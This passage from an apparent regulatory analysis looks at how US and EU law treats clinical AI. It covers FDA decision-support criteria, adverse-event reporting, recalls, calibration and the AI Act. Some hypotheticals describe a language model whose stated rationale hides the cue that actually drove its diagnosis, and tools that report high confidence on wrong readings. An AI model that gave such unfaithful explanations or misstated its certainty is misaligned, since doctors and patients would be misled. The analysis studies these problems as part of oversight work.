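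The wording also gives vendors a lot of freedom. They should summarise the "general approach" behind the recommendations, at a level of detail that suits the user, and the software's logic is only an example of what the summary could include. The January update added advice to avoid "information overload" by putting the information most relevant to the decision first. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March public briefing, staff said that the recommendations had not fundamentally changed. Brevity is sensible, since few doctors would read 40 pages of documentation, but the vendor chooses what to put first, and a tool's weaknesses may end up where doctors won't read about them.

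### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA also takes account of automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt. The agency considers the bias stronger in emergencies, when there is little time to weigh other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion no matter how much its maker discloses. This makes devices of sepsis and stroke alarms, and of programs that predict a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. The 24-hour mark is not a fixed limit, and FDA staff said at the briefing that some software that warns of harm within a day could still qualify for the exemption.

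Excluding urgent decisions removes the cases where review is least likely to work, but doesn't make review reliable in the rest. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the deliberate errors still misled many of them. A discharge summary may not be urgent, but a doctor with 30 to sign before going home has little time for each. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the professional has "sufficient time and training".

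### When the software gives only one answer

Software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment fails the third criterion, because its output is a directive rather than a set of options. The January 2026 guidance made an exception: the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change this policy without a new act of Congress.

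The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products.

| Purpose | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still oversees the product |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting cardiovascular events | Future risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Choosing care for back pain | Chronic pain | Acute pain after an injury |
| Drafting a radiology report with a diagnosis | Works from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
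| Recommending an antibiotic | Uses symptoms and previous treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data |

A product like the GPT-5 version in Song and colleagues' study, which worked from a radiologist's description, could therefore avoid FDA review, even though persuasive rationales can mislead readers.

Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The guidance gives no figure for "highly improbable", and in practice that decision would often have to be based on the software's own estimates. Suppose the software shows one diagnosis whenever its confidence exceeds 95%. If answers at that level are right only 75% of the time, one in four of these patients will have a different disease, and the doctor will see no alternative. The policy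 is therefore riskiest with overconfident models, which are also the most likely to present a single answer.

### Three invented products

The table applies the criteria to an image reader, a chat assistant that suggests diagnoses to doctors, and a program that drafts discharge summaries.

| Criterion | Image reader | Chat assistant | Discharge summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Fails | Passes | Passes |
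| 2. Medical information | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Options for a professional | Fails if it gives a diagnosis | Passes with a list of diagnoses | Passes |
| 4. Basis open to review | Makes no difference | Depends on disclosure and urgency | Depends on what it reveals about its sources |

The image reader marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays and writes a paragraph about each. It is a device because it analyses images, regardless of how good its explanations are.

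The chat assistant is harder to classify because its status can change with the question. It could be exempt when a doctor describes a patient's months of thirst and tiredness, adds two blood sugar results, and receives a ranked list of possible diagnoses with diabetes at the top. But if the doctor asks whether chest pain and raised cardiac enzymes indicate a heart attack, the assistant is acting as a device because the decision is urgent. It would also be a device if it accepted a photograph of a rash, or if its maker intended it for patients. A vendor that wants the exemption may have to block some of the questions that doctors most want to ask.

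The FDA lists discharge papers among the summaries that can meet the third criterion, and one of its examples is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps. To meet the fourth criterion, the software would need to show which records it used and what was missing. Under the guidance, the inputs behind a recommendation should also "not omit material information". A program that recommends penicillin after skipping the note that recorded an allergy would have trouble meeting that standard.

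A summariser that makes no recommendations might not have to meet the fourth criterion. The Cures Act separately exempts software that only displays or stores certain patient data, and the FDA doesn't count such software as decision support. An AI summariser does more than display a record, because it selects and rewrites information. If a vendor could still use this exemption, it would have no duty under the fourth criterion to reveal which notes the software had skipped.

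### Whether a rationale counts as the basis

A language model can always write a rationale, but tests of faithfulness show that the rationale may not describe what determined the answer. The law does not define "basis", so it is unclear whether such a rationale meets the fourth criterion.

Suppose a man has had a painful, swollen toe on and off for months. His uric acid is slightly raised, he has patches of psoriasis, and his referral letter suggests gout. A chat assistant answers "gout", cites the toe and the uric acid, and links to a guideline. When someone deletes the suggestion from the letter, the assistant answers "psoriatic arthritis". The suggestion determined the first answer, but the assistant's rationale doesn't mention it.

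On one reading, the basis is the evidence the software presents. The doctor can examine the toe, confirm the blood result and decide whether the guideline supports gout. The law's stated purpose is to prevent doctors from relying primarily on the software, and a doctor who has worked through the evidence is not relying primarily on it. Similarly, a colleague may think of gout because of a patient they saw last week, but another doctor can still assess the reasons the colleague gives.

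The FDA's examples offer some support for this reading. One is a ranked list of depression treatments that fails the fourth criterion because users can't see the full reports of the studies behind it, or which studies best match the patient. Both faults concern evidence that a doctor could check, not the software's internal workings.

On the other reading, the basis is whatever produced the recommendation. Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It doesn't qualify for the exemption, partly because doctors can't identify "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The software also discloses too little about its inputs and data, so the example doesn't establish that hiding the key variables would be enough to disqualify it. But "influenced" refers to causes, and the key variable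 in the man's case was the suggestion in the letter. Elsewhere the guidance recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient.

The two readings give the same result for a program that follows written rules. If it recommends a drug because the patient meets three conditions in a guideline, those conditions are both the evidence for the recommendation and its cause. With a language model, the evidence and the cause can differ.

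Taken alone, the first reading allows too much. A program could choose a diagnosis at random from five plausible ones, then have a language model write a case for it with genuine citations. Every cited fact might be true and open to inspection, yet the doctor would be reviewing an argument that the model could have written for any of the five. The doctor could recognize the problem from the program's poor study results, if they were disclosed, but not from the rationale. A one-sided rationale also makes checking harder. The doctor with the gout answer would find both cited facts correct and might not think about the psoriasis.

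The FDA clearly doesn't intend a strict version of the second reading, which would exclude any software that uses a large language model, because nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches an answer. The agency's guidance accepts AI techniques as a possible basis for recommendations, and staff said at the briefing that software using a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. They did not explain what would be sufficient.

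A weaker version of the second reading fits the guidance better. A vendor would have to identify the inputs that strongly influence the answer, but not explain the model's internal calculations. The vendor could find these inputs with the tests researchers use to measure faithfulness. The results would be imperfect, but they would reveal a model that follows referral letters. The software could then list the letter's suggestion among its inputs or withhold it from the model. Neither remedy depends on the model's explanation being accurate.

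The FDA does not require such tests. It says developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion, and it may ask for the results if it doubts that a product qualifies. Staff had no specific recommendations for this testing. If a vendor only asks doctors whether they understand the explanation, a persuasive but unfaithful rationale will score well. A better test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors reject.

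### Clearance by comparison with an older product

Software that is a device usually reaches the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale by comparing their intended use, technology and test performance. This is the usual route for moderate-risk (Class II) devices, which include most AI devices. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use de novo classification. High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval supported by clinical evidence.

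For example, DeepHealth obtained 510(k) clearance in September 2026 for software that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The software runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Doctors don't need to be able to review how such a product reached its result, because the FDA assesses the evidence for its safety and effectiveness instead.

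Comparing a new product with an older one is a reasonable way to assess whether the new one finds as many fractures, but it may do less to improve how devices report uncertainty. If the older product displayed a score that nobody had tested for calibration, a new product with a similar score could be equivalent in this respect too.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should include in their applications and labelling. The draft recommended reporting performance with confidence intervals and telling users about the model's inputs, outputs and known limitations. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a study's result, not about an individual patient. If a tool reads 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, its accuracy is 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. That estimate is precise, but the tool could still have reported 99% confidence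 in each of its 100 wrong readings. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final.

Clearance also applies to a device as it was when the FDA assessed it. A maker normally needs a new submission for a significant change, but since 2022 the law has allowed it to submit a plan for future changes and then make them without returning to the FDA each time. An update that makes a model more accurate can also alter what its scores mean, so a good plan would include retesting calibration.

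### Generative AI devices

As of late November 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any medical device that uses generative AI, which includes the language models behind chat assistants and scribes. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June. After the FDA published a discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that there were still none, although the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component.

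Late in November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit sale, and Harrison.ai describes the product as investigational. The company notes that only 16% of devices with the designation have received authorisation. In its internal tests, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is a benefit if it holds up in use, but the figure doesn't measure how often the drafts report abnormalities that aren't there.

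Language models are nevertheless in wide clinical use, mostly in products that their makers consider outside the device rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She says companies are concentrating on administrative tools and software that follows established guidelines because nobody wants to be the first to go through an untried review. The FDA has also admitted some generative AI products to a pilot programme that exempts them from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use.

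The August paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. It acknowledges that the usual method of testing software on a representative sample may not work because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the alternative under consideration, in which the FDA would assess a model somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. The model would first face standard benchmarks and then clinical checks, such as running on real cases without affecting care. The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

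A device could pass many existing benchmarks while guessing with high confidence, so the choice of benchmark would matter a great deal for misreporting. The FDA's outline lists "safety behavior" among the things to measure, which could include tests with missing images, incomplete histories and penalties for confident errors.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could suit models that vendors update often, but it only works if someone notices the errors. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, says the FDA has suggested this approach before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

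Any formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA's paper doesn't address which generative AI functions are devices, so the status of a chat assistant or summariser still depends on the existing criteria.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for exempt software. The FDA does not assess it before sale, so doctors must rely on the vendor's disclosures and the model's own explanation of its reasoning.

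## Surgical navigation reports and the US adverse event database

Makers of AI medical devices have to tell the FDA about certain injuries and malfunctions that happen after sale. Some of the best-known reports concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows where the surgeon's instruments are inside the patient's head.

Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since.

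The reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. If the allegations are true, TruDi displayed wrong positions as if they were correct, and surgeons could detect the error only by noticing that the position didn't fit the anatomy.

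The two stroke patients sued in Texas, and both cases were ongoing in February 2026. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. One patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

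Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

### Why the TruDi reports can't settle the cause

Reports rose from under three a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. But they don't include how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about the same incident.

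Other navigation systems have similar problems. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,857 adverse events in FDA reports on sinus navigation from 2018 to 2022. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems. The odds of a brain fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems, although the reports included only 14 leaks. Even a navigation system without AI could therefore show a surgeon the wrong position and lead to an injury.

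Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. To display an instrument's tip in the right place, the system also needs correct measurements for that instrument. Four TruDi recalls involved errors in these measurements. RegDataLab (2021), RegDataLab (2024) and RegDataLab (2025) reproduce the FDA's records of three of them, and *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) is the FDA's own online record of the fourth.

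| Recall began | Product | Units | Stated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Instruments incorrectly calibrated |
| September 2023 | Navigation system used with certain curettes | 141 | Displayed tip location differed from the actual one |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Instruments incorrectly calibrated |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapter | 1,198 | Some combinations of parts might not meet the specified accuracy |

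"Calibrated" here refers to the fit between an instrument and the tracking system. None of the problem descriptions mentions machine learning. The 2023 recall best supports the plaintiffs' argument, because the FDA attributed it to a "software design change". But the recall record doesn't identify the change, which could have been to code that doesn't use machine learning.

The FDA's database doesn't contain the material an investigator would need to find out whether AI caused an injury: the patient's scan, the instrument and a log of what the screen displayed. With these, the investigator could replay the operation with the machine-learning features switched off and see whether the error remained.

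### How a report reaches the database

The FDA has published device reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains when manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report.

A report usually begins when a doctor, nurse or patient notices a problem and tells the hospital or the maker. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, normally within ten working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

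The maker must then decide whether the event is reportable. It must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is usually 30 days after the maker learns of the event, but five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. An event can also be reportable because of a faulty design, poor labelling or a user's mistake, even if the device did not break down.

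An adverse event report names the device and classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It has fields for the date, the location, the reporter's occupation and whether the reporter is a health professional, along with a written account and codes for the type of problem. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the international coding scheme has 27 main categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI systems. The main fields do not include the software's confidence in its result.

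The FDA is moving these reports to a new database. In March 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) for drugs, vaccines and other products, and planned to replace MAUDE with it in May. Chen (2026), a consultant's guide for device companies, described the old reports as already transferred in early June. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) says that the new system is meant to make reports available in close to real time and that the electronic forms will no longer support some event codes. These changes make reports easier to find but don't require anyone to report overconfidence.

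### What happens to a confident wrong reading

Suppose an AI program reads a chest X-ray as clear with 96% confidence, but the patient has a small lung tumour. The radiologist agrees with the program and sends the patient home. Eight months later, another hospital finds the tumour and starts treatment without looking at the old X-ray, so nobody discovers the program's error or reports it.

Even if a doctor compares the two images and sees the tumour on the first, the hospital may treat the case as a radiologist's mistake, because the radiologist signed the report and the program's reading may not be in the patient's chart. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons device events in general go unreported. Staff may not connect the event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where people don't usually report events.

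The radiologist might instead complain to the maker. Its engineers would find that the program had run normally. If the program missed one tumour in ten in the study that supported its clearance, they could conclude that this was one of the expected misses and that the device had worked as designed. The maker would still have to consider whether the program contributed to a serious injury, which is hard to establish when the harm is an eight-month delay and a doctor also read the scan.

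Some makers do report such cases. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose HeartFlow heart analysis came back negative in 2019. The result was a false negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow reported an injury, although it concluded after investigating that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues therefore consider the classification inaccurate. But the doctor received a wrong result either way, and the database would have missed this case if makers reported only proven software faults.

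Medtronic also disputed claims that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. At least 16 reports made such claims. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, with no harm to patients. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or data display problems, but declined to explain every case fully. The company may be right, but a doctor who can't see an abnormal rhythm because of a display problem has still received a misleading result, even if the algorithm detected the rhythm.

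Even a complete set of individual reports might not reveal overconfidence. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. Its calibration error is 50 percentage points. But a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report a malfunction, because the device gave that patient a 20% chance of not having the disease.

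### What researchers found in the reports

Babic and colleagues analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on FDA-authorised AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). Malfunctions made up 91% of all the reports, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

The large counts don't show that those two products are the most dangerous, because they may be more widely used or their makers may report more diligently. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, including a false result from an expired test strip. The database also recorded two deaths among users of the monitor, but the family member who called the company in each case did not link the death to the monitor. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the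 right people, which could kill a patient.

Many reports also lacked basic facts, and those on AI devices were less complete than device reports in general.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

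The missing location is a particular problem for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If the reports of overconfident readings all came from one clinic with an unusual scanner, nobody could see the pattern in the published data.

In a 2024 review, Handley and colleagues examined whether the reports contain enough detail to identify an AI problem. Of 429 reports on AI-enabled devices, they judged that 108 (25%) potentially involved the AI and that 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Counting only the reports with a clear AI link could therefore miss a large share of the problems that involved AI.

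The Reuters investigation found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The real share could be higher, since whoever files a report may not know that software was involved. Reports that blame the AI can also lack detail. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures", but did not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

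Safety problems with medical AI often start with the input data rather than the algorithm. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events from MAUDE. Problems with acquiring the data that the AI needed accounted for 82% of them, while device problems, including algorithms, accounted for 11%. Software doesn't cause a blurred scan, but if it accepts one and returns an ordinary-looking result, it misreports its own uncertainty. An event report that attributes the problem to the scan may not mention this.

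Most AI devices have no reports in the US adverse event database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. The events included 30 injuries and one death. The other 95% of devices may be safe or little used, or their errors may have gone unnoticed. A hospital that searches the database before buying a device can't tell which explanation is right.

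### Recalls

A company can recall a device because of its own tests or a pattern of complaints, before a patient is harmed, so recalls can reveal errors that individual reports miss. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a misreport, accounted for 109 of the recalls.

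Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research reported for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. A single product could have many recalls, because the study counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately.

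Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as company type and medical specialty. Testing a device on patients or old records may catch errors before sale. The study can't prove this, because companies that skip such testing may also differ in other ways. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

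The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. If a company found that its device's confidence scores were too high, it might correct them in a routine update. Doctors who had relied on the old scores might never learn that those scores were wrong.

### Proposals to change reporting

Babic and colleagues propose that makers report on how their devices perform across many patients, as well as on individual events. A maker would update the FDA every three months if it had significantly changed the training data or if hospitals were using the device in substantially different conditions. It would also report how well the device worked in different groups of patients.

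One of the problems they want makers to track is concept drift, a change in the relationship between the software's input and the patient's actual condition. Suppose a pattern on a scan is four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. At the hospital where the maker tested the software, half the patients have the disease, so the software correctly reports an 80% chance of disease for anyone with the pattern. A screening clinic then starts using the software, but only one in ten of its patients has the disease. Among 1,000 patients there, the pattern might appear in 40 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not. The true chance for a patient with the pattern is then 40 / 130, or about 31%, but the software still reports 80%. The software still works as designed, and no single patient's case would show the error.

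The other two problems are covariate shift, in which the patients differ from those in the training data, and instability, in which similar patients get very different results. Babic and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so would wrongly classify harmless moles as cancer more often in pale patients. Makers could look for such errors by comparing results for pairs of similar patients.

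Regular updates would help with overconfidence only if they included calibration. To measure calibration, a maker would need patients' final diagnoses, which hospitals hold and which may take months to emerge. Checking a random sample of readings would take less work than following every patient, but rare errors would be easy to miss.

Babic and colleagues also want serious injuries and deaths to be independently investigated before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate, but an investigation can take a long time, and other hospitals would be using the device in the meantime. It might be better to publish the report promptly and add the findings later. They also discuss standard labels, like those on food, that would tell doctors which patients the maker had tested the device on.

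The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change the reporting form, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The association points out that the categories of malfunction, injury and death give no details of AI-specific risks, and it wants the system to account for bias, hallucinations and declining performance. A box for "stated high confidence but was wrong" would be simple to add, but a doctor would still have to notice the error.

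### The case for existing controls

Device companies oppose a separate monitoring system for AI. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, two trade groups, argue that the FDA's quality rules already require manufacturers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with products that don't meet their specifications. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says manufacturers already collect device logs and other data from real use. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, wants compulsory studies after sale for high-risk devices and lighter rules for low-risk ones.

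The objection to duplicate paperwork is reasonable. The quality rules apply even to problems that never injure anyone, and a manufacturer with good logs may notice a change in its device's scores long before a hospital does. Manufacturers could measure calibration under their existing quality systems without a new rule.

But the existing rules don't ensure that it will. Complaints come from people who have noticed a problem, and a log of the software's output doesn't show whether the output was correct. RAPS also reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems FDA inspectors have found under the updated quality rules. That finding covers all devices, not just those with AI, but it weakens the argument that regulators can rely on companies' complaint systems to catch errors that are unusually hard to see.

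### The FDA's work on monitoring after sale

These arguments were responses to a discussion paper that the FDA published in autumn 2025. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* explains that the agency was concerned about changes in patients, clinical practice and data that can make a device less reliable after sale. Makers mostly assess their devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are poor predictors of how the devices will behave in a changing hospital. The FDA asked which performance measures companies and hospitals use, where they get their data, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects performance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

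The FDA does not appear to have turned the paper into guidance or binding rules since then. It has replaced its databases, and in August 2026 its paper on generative AI again raised the idea of closer monitoring after sale. Neither step requires manufacturers to measure calibration in use.

Staff shortages may make new monitoring harder. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for imaging and software had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. These scientists had tried to "break" devices' AI models and checked whether performance declined over time. Another unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA was still applying the same rigorous standards and recruiting people with AI expertise.

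### Software outside the system

The duty to report applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover decision support that qualifies for the Cures Act exemption or administrative tools such as many AI scribes. If an exempt chat assistant confidently recommends the wrong drug and a patient dies, its vendor has no duty to report the death to the FDA as a device event. In practice, the same is likely true of software that is legally a device but for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules.

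Suppose a summariser skips a note about a penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes the drug. The hospital might record a prescribing error in its own safety system and complain to the vendor, which might correct the software. But the vendor would not have to warn its other customers through the FDA, and a researcher searching the public database would probably not find the case.

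## What European and British rules require a tool to disclose

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. If a company intends its software to help diagnose or treat patients, the software is a medical device, and two EU laws can apply to it. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, already applies. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many industries, but most of its duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

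A hypothetical chest X-ray tool can illustrate how both laws apply. Its maker declares 90% accuracy, and the tool marks some readings "certain".

| Reading | X-rays | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "certain" | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Not marked | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The tool meets its declared accuracy, but a doctor who trusts the label will skip the readings that most need checking. This could happen if the tool learned to treat a chest drain as proof of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert drains to treat one, so some patients with a drain have already recovered.

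### Stating accuracy and limits

Device law classifies software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the product must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to do this work. Most other software is in class I, where the manufacturer usually declares compliance itself.

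The X-ray tool would need a notified body's approval. Its maker would have to show that the tool is accurate enough for its purpose and state the limits of that accuracy. The instructions would have to describe the tool's performance, remaining risks and limitations on use. The maker could give the 90% figure, describe the patients in the study and warn against using blurred images. The regulation doesn't mention calibration or expressly require a separate accuracy figure for the readings marked "certain".

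A strict notified body could still object to the label. If the maker knew that 30% of the "certain" readings were wrong, this would be a remaining risk that doctors should know about. Article 7 also prohibits text that may mislead users about a device's performance, whether in its labelling, instructions or advertising or when the maker puts it on the market. It is debatable whether this covers a word the software displays beside a scan. It would more clearly cover an advertisement promising that doctors can rely on "certain" readings.

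Both objections apply only if someone has calculated the 30% figure. A maker that has measured only average accuracy could truthfully report that it knows of no problem with the label.

No article requires the tool to abstain either. The regulation does require makers to reduce risks as far as possible, and it ranks safer design above warnings to users. A notified body that recognised the problem could therefore ask why the tool doesn't withhold its reading when a drain is visible, instead of accepting a warning about drains in the manual.

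### Reporting errors after sale

Under Article 87, the European Union requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident can be a malfunction, a decline in performance, an undesirable side-effect, or "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat.

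Suppose the tool marks a collapsed lung "certain" in a patient who has recovered, so the doctor leaves the drain in for another week and the patient develops a serious infection. The definition covers indirect harm like this. The maker could respond that the error was expected, given the tool's known error rate of 10%. That response is weaker because incidents aren't limited to malfunctions, and the authority could treat the unexplained label as inadequate information.

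The authority would still have to hear about the case. The regulation requires member states to encourage doctors and patients to report incidents, but Article 87 places the duty to report on manufacturers. As in the US system, a confident error that nobody notices is never reported.

In the European Union, Article 88 is meant to catch patterns that are not visible in single reports. It requires manufacturers to report any "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable risks. The increase is measured against the frequency or severity that the manufacturer could foresee. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period, and sets them out in its plan for monitoring the device after sale.

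If the X-ray tool has been wrong in 30% of its "certain" readings since it went on sale, its error rate hasn't increased, so there is no trend to report. A maker that counts all errors together could also miss a new problem. Suppose that before an update, 10 of every 200 "certain" readings were wrong, along with 90 of the other 800. After the update, 60 of the "certain" readings and 40 of the others are wrong. The total is still 100, even though confident errors are six times as common.

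The manufacturer also sees only the errors that hospitals report. If hospitals reported one wrong reading in 20, the manufacturer would receive about five complaints per 1,000 X-rays both before and after the update. Complaints might fall, because doctors check readings marked "certain" less often. Trend reporting could detect the change if the manufacturer tracked "certain" readings separately and compared a sample of them with patients' final diagnoses. The device law requires manufacturers to collect performance data actively, but Article 88 lets them choose what to count.

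The EU's law on laboratory tests is more explicit about wrong results than its law on medical devices. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, a draft guide for companies, explains that trend reporting covers "expected erroneous results" under the laboratory test law, where the device law refers to expected side-effects. An X-ray program falls under the device law, which doesn't list wrong readings, though they may still count as incidents.

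### What the AI Act would add

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, which generally means class IIa or above. Four of its articles are particularly relevant to the information a tool provides about itself.

| Article | Main duty | What it would mean for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give users the information they need to interpret the output, including accuracy and known limitations | The maker should explain what "certain" means |
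| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias | A doctor must be able to disregard a "certain" reading |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and declare the accuracy measures in the instructions | The maker must declare a figure, which could be the 90% |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | For devices, only breaches of fundamental rights |

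Article 13 comes closest to requiring calibration. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and a doctor can't interpret "certain" without knowing how often readings with that label are right. An authority could reasonably ask for that figure, but the article doesn't mention it. A maker could argue that it is enough to define "certain" as "the model's score exceeds 0.95", which would be accurate but wouldn't tell the doctor that three in ten of these readings are wrong.

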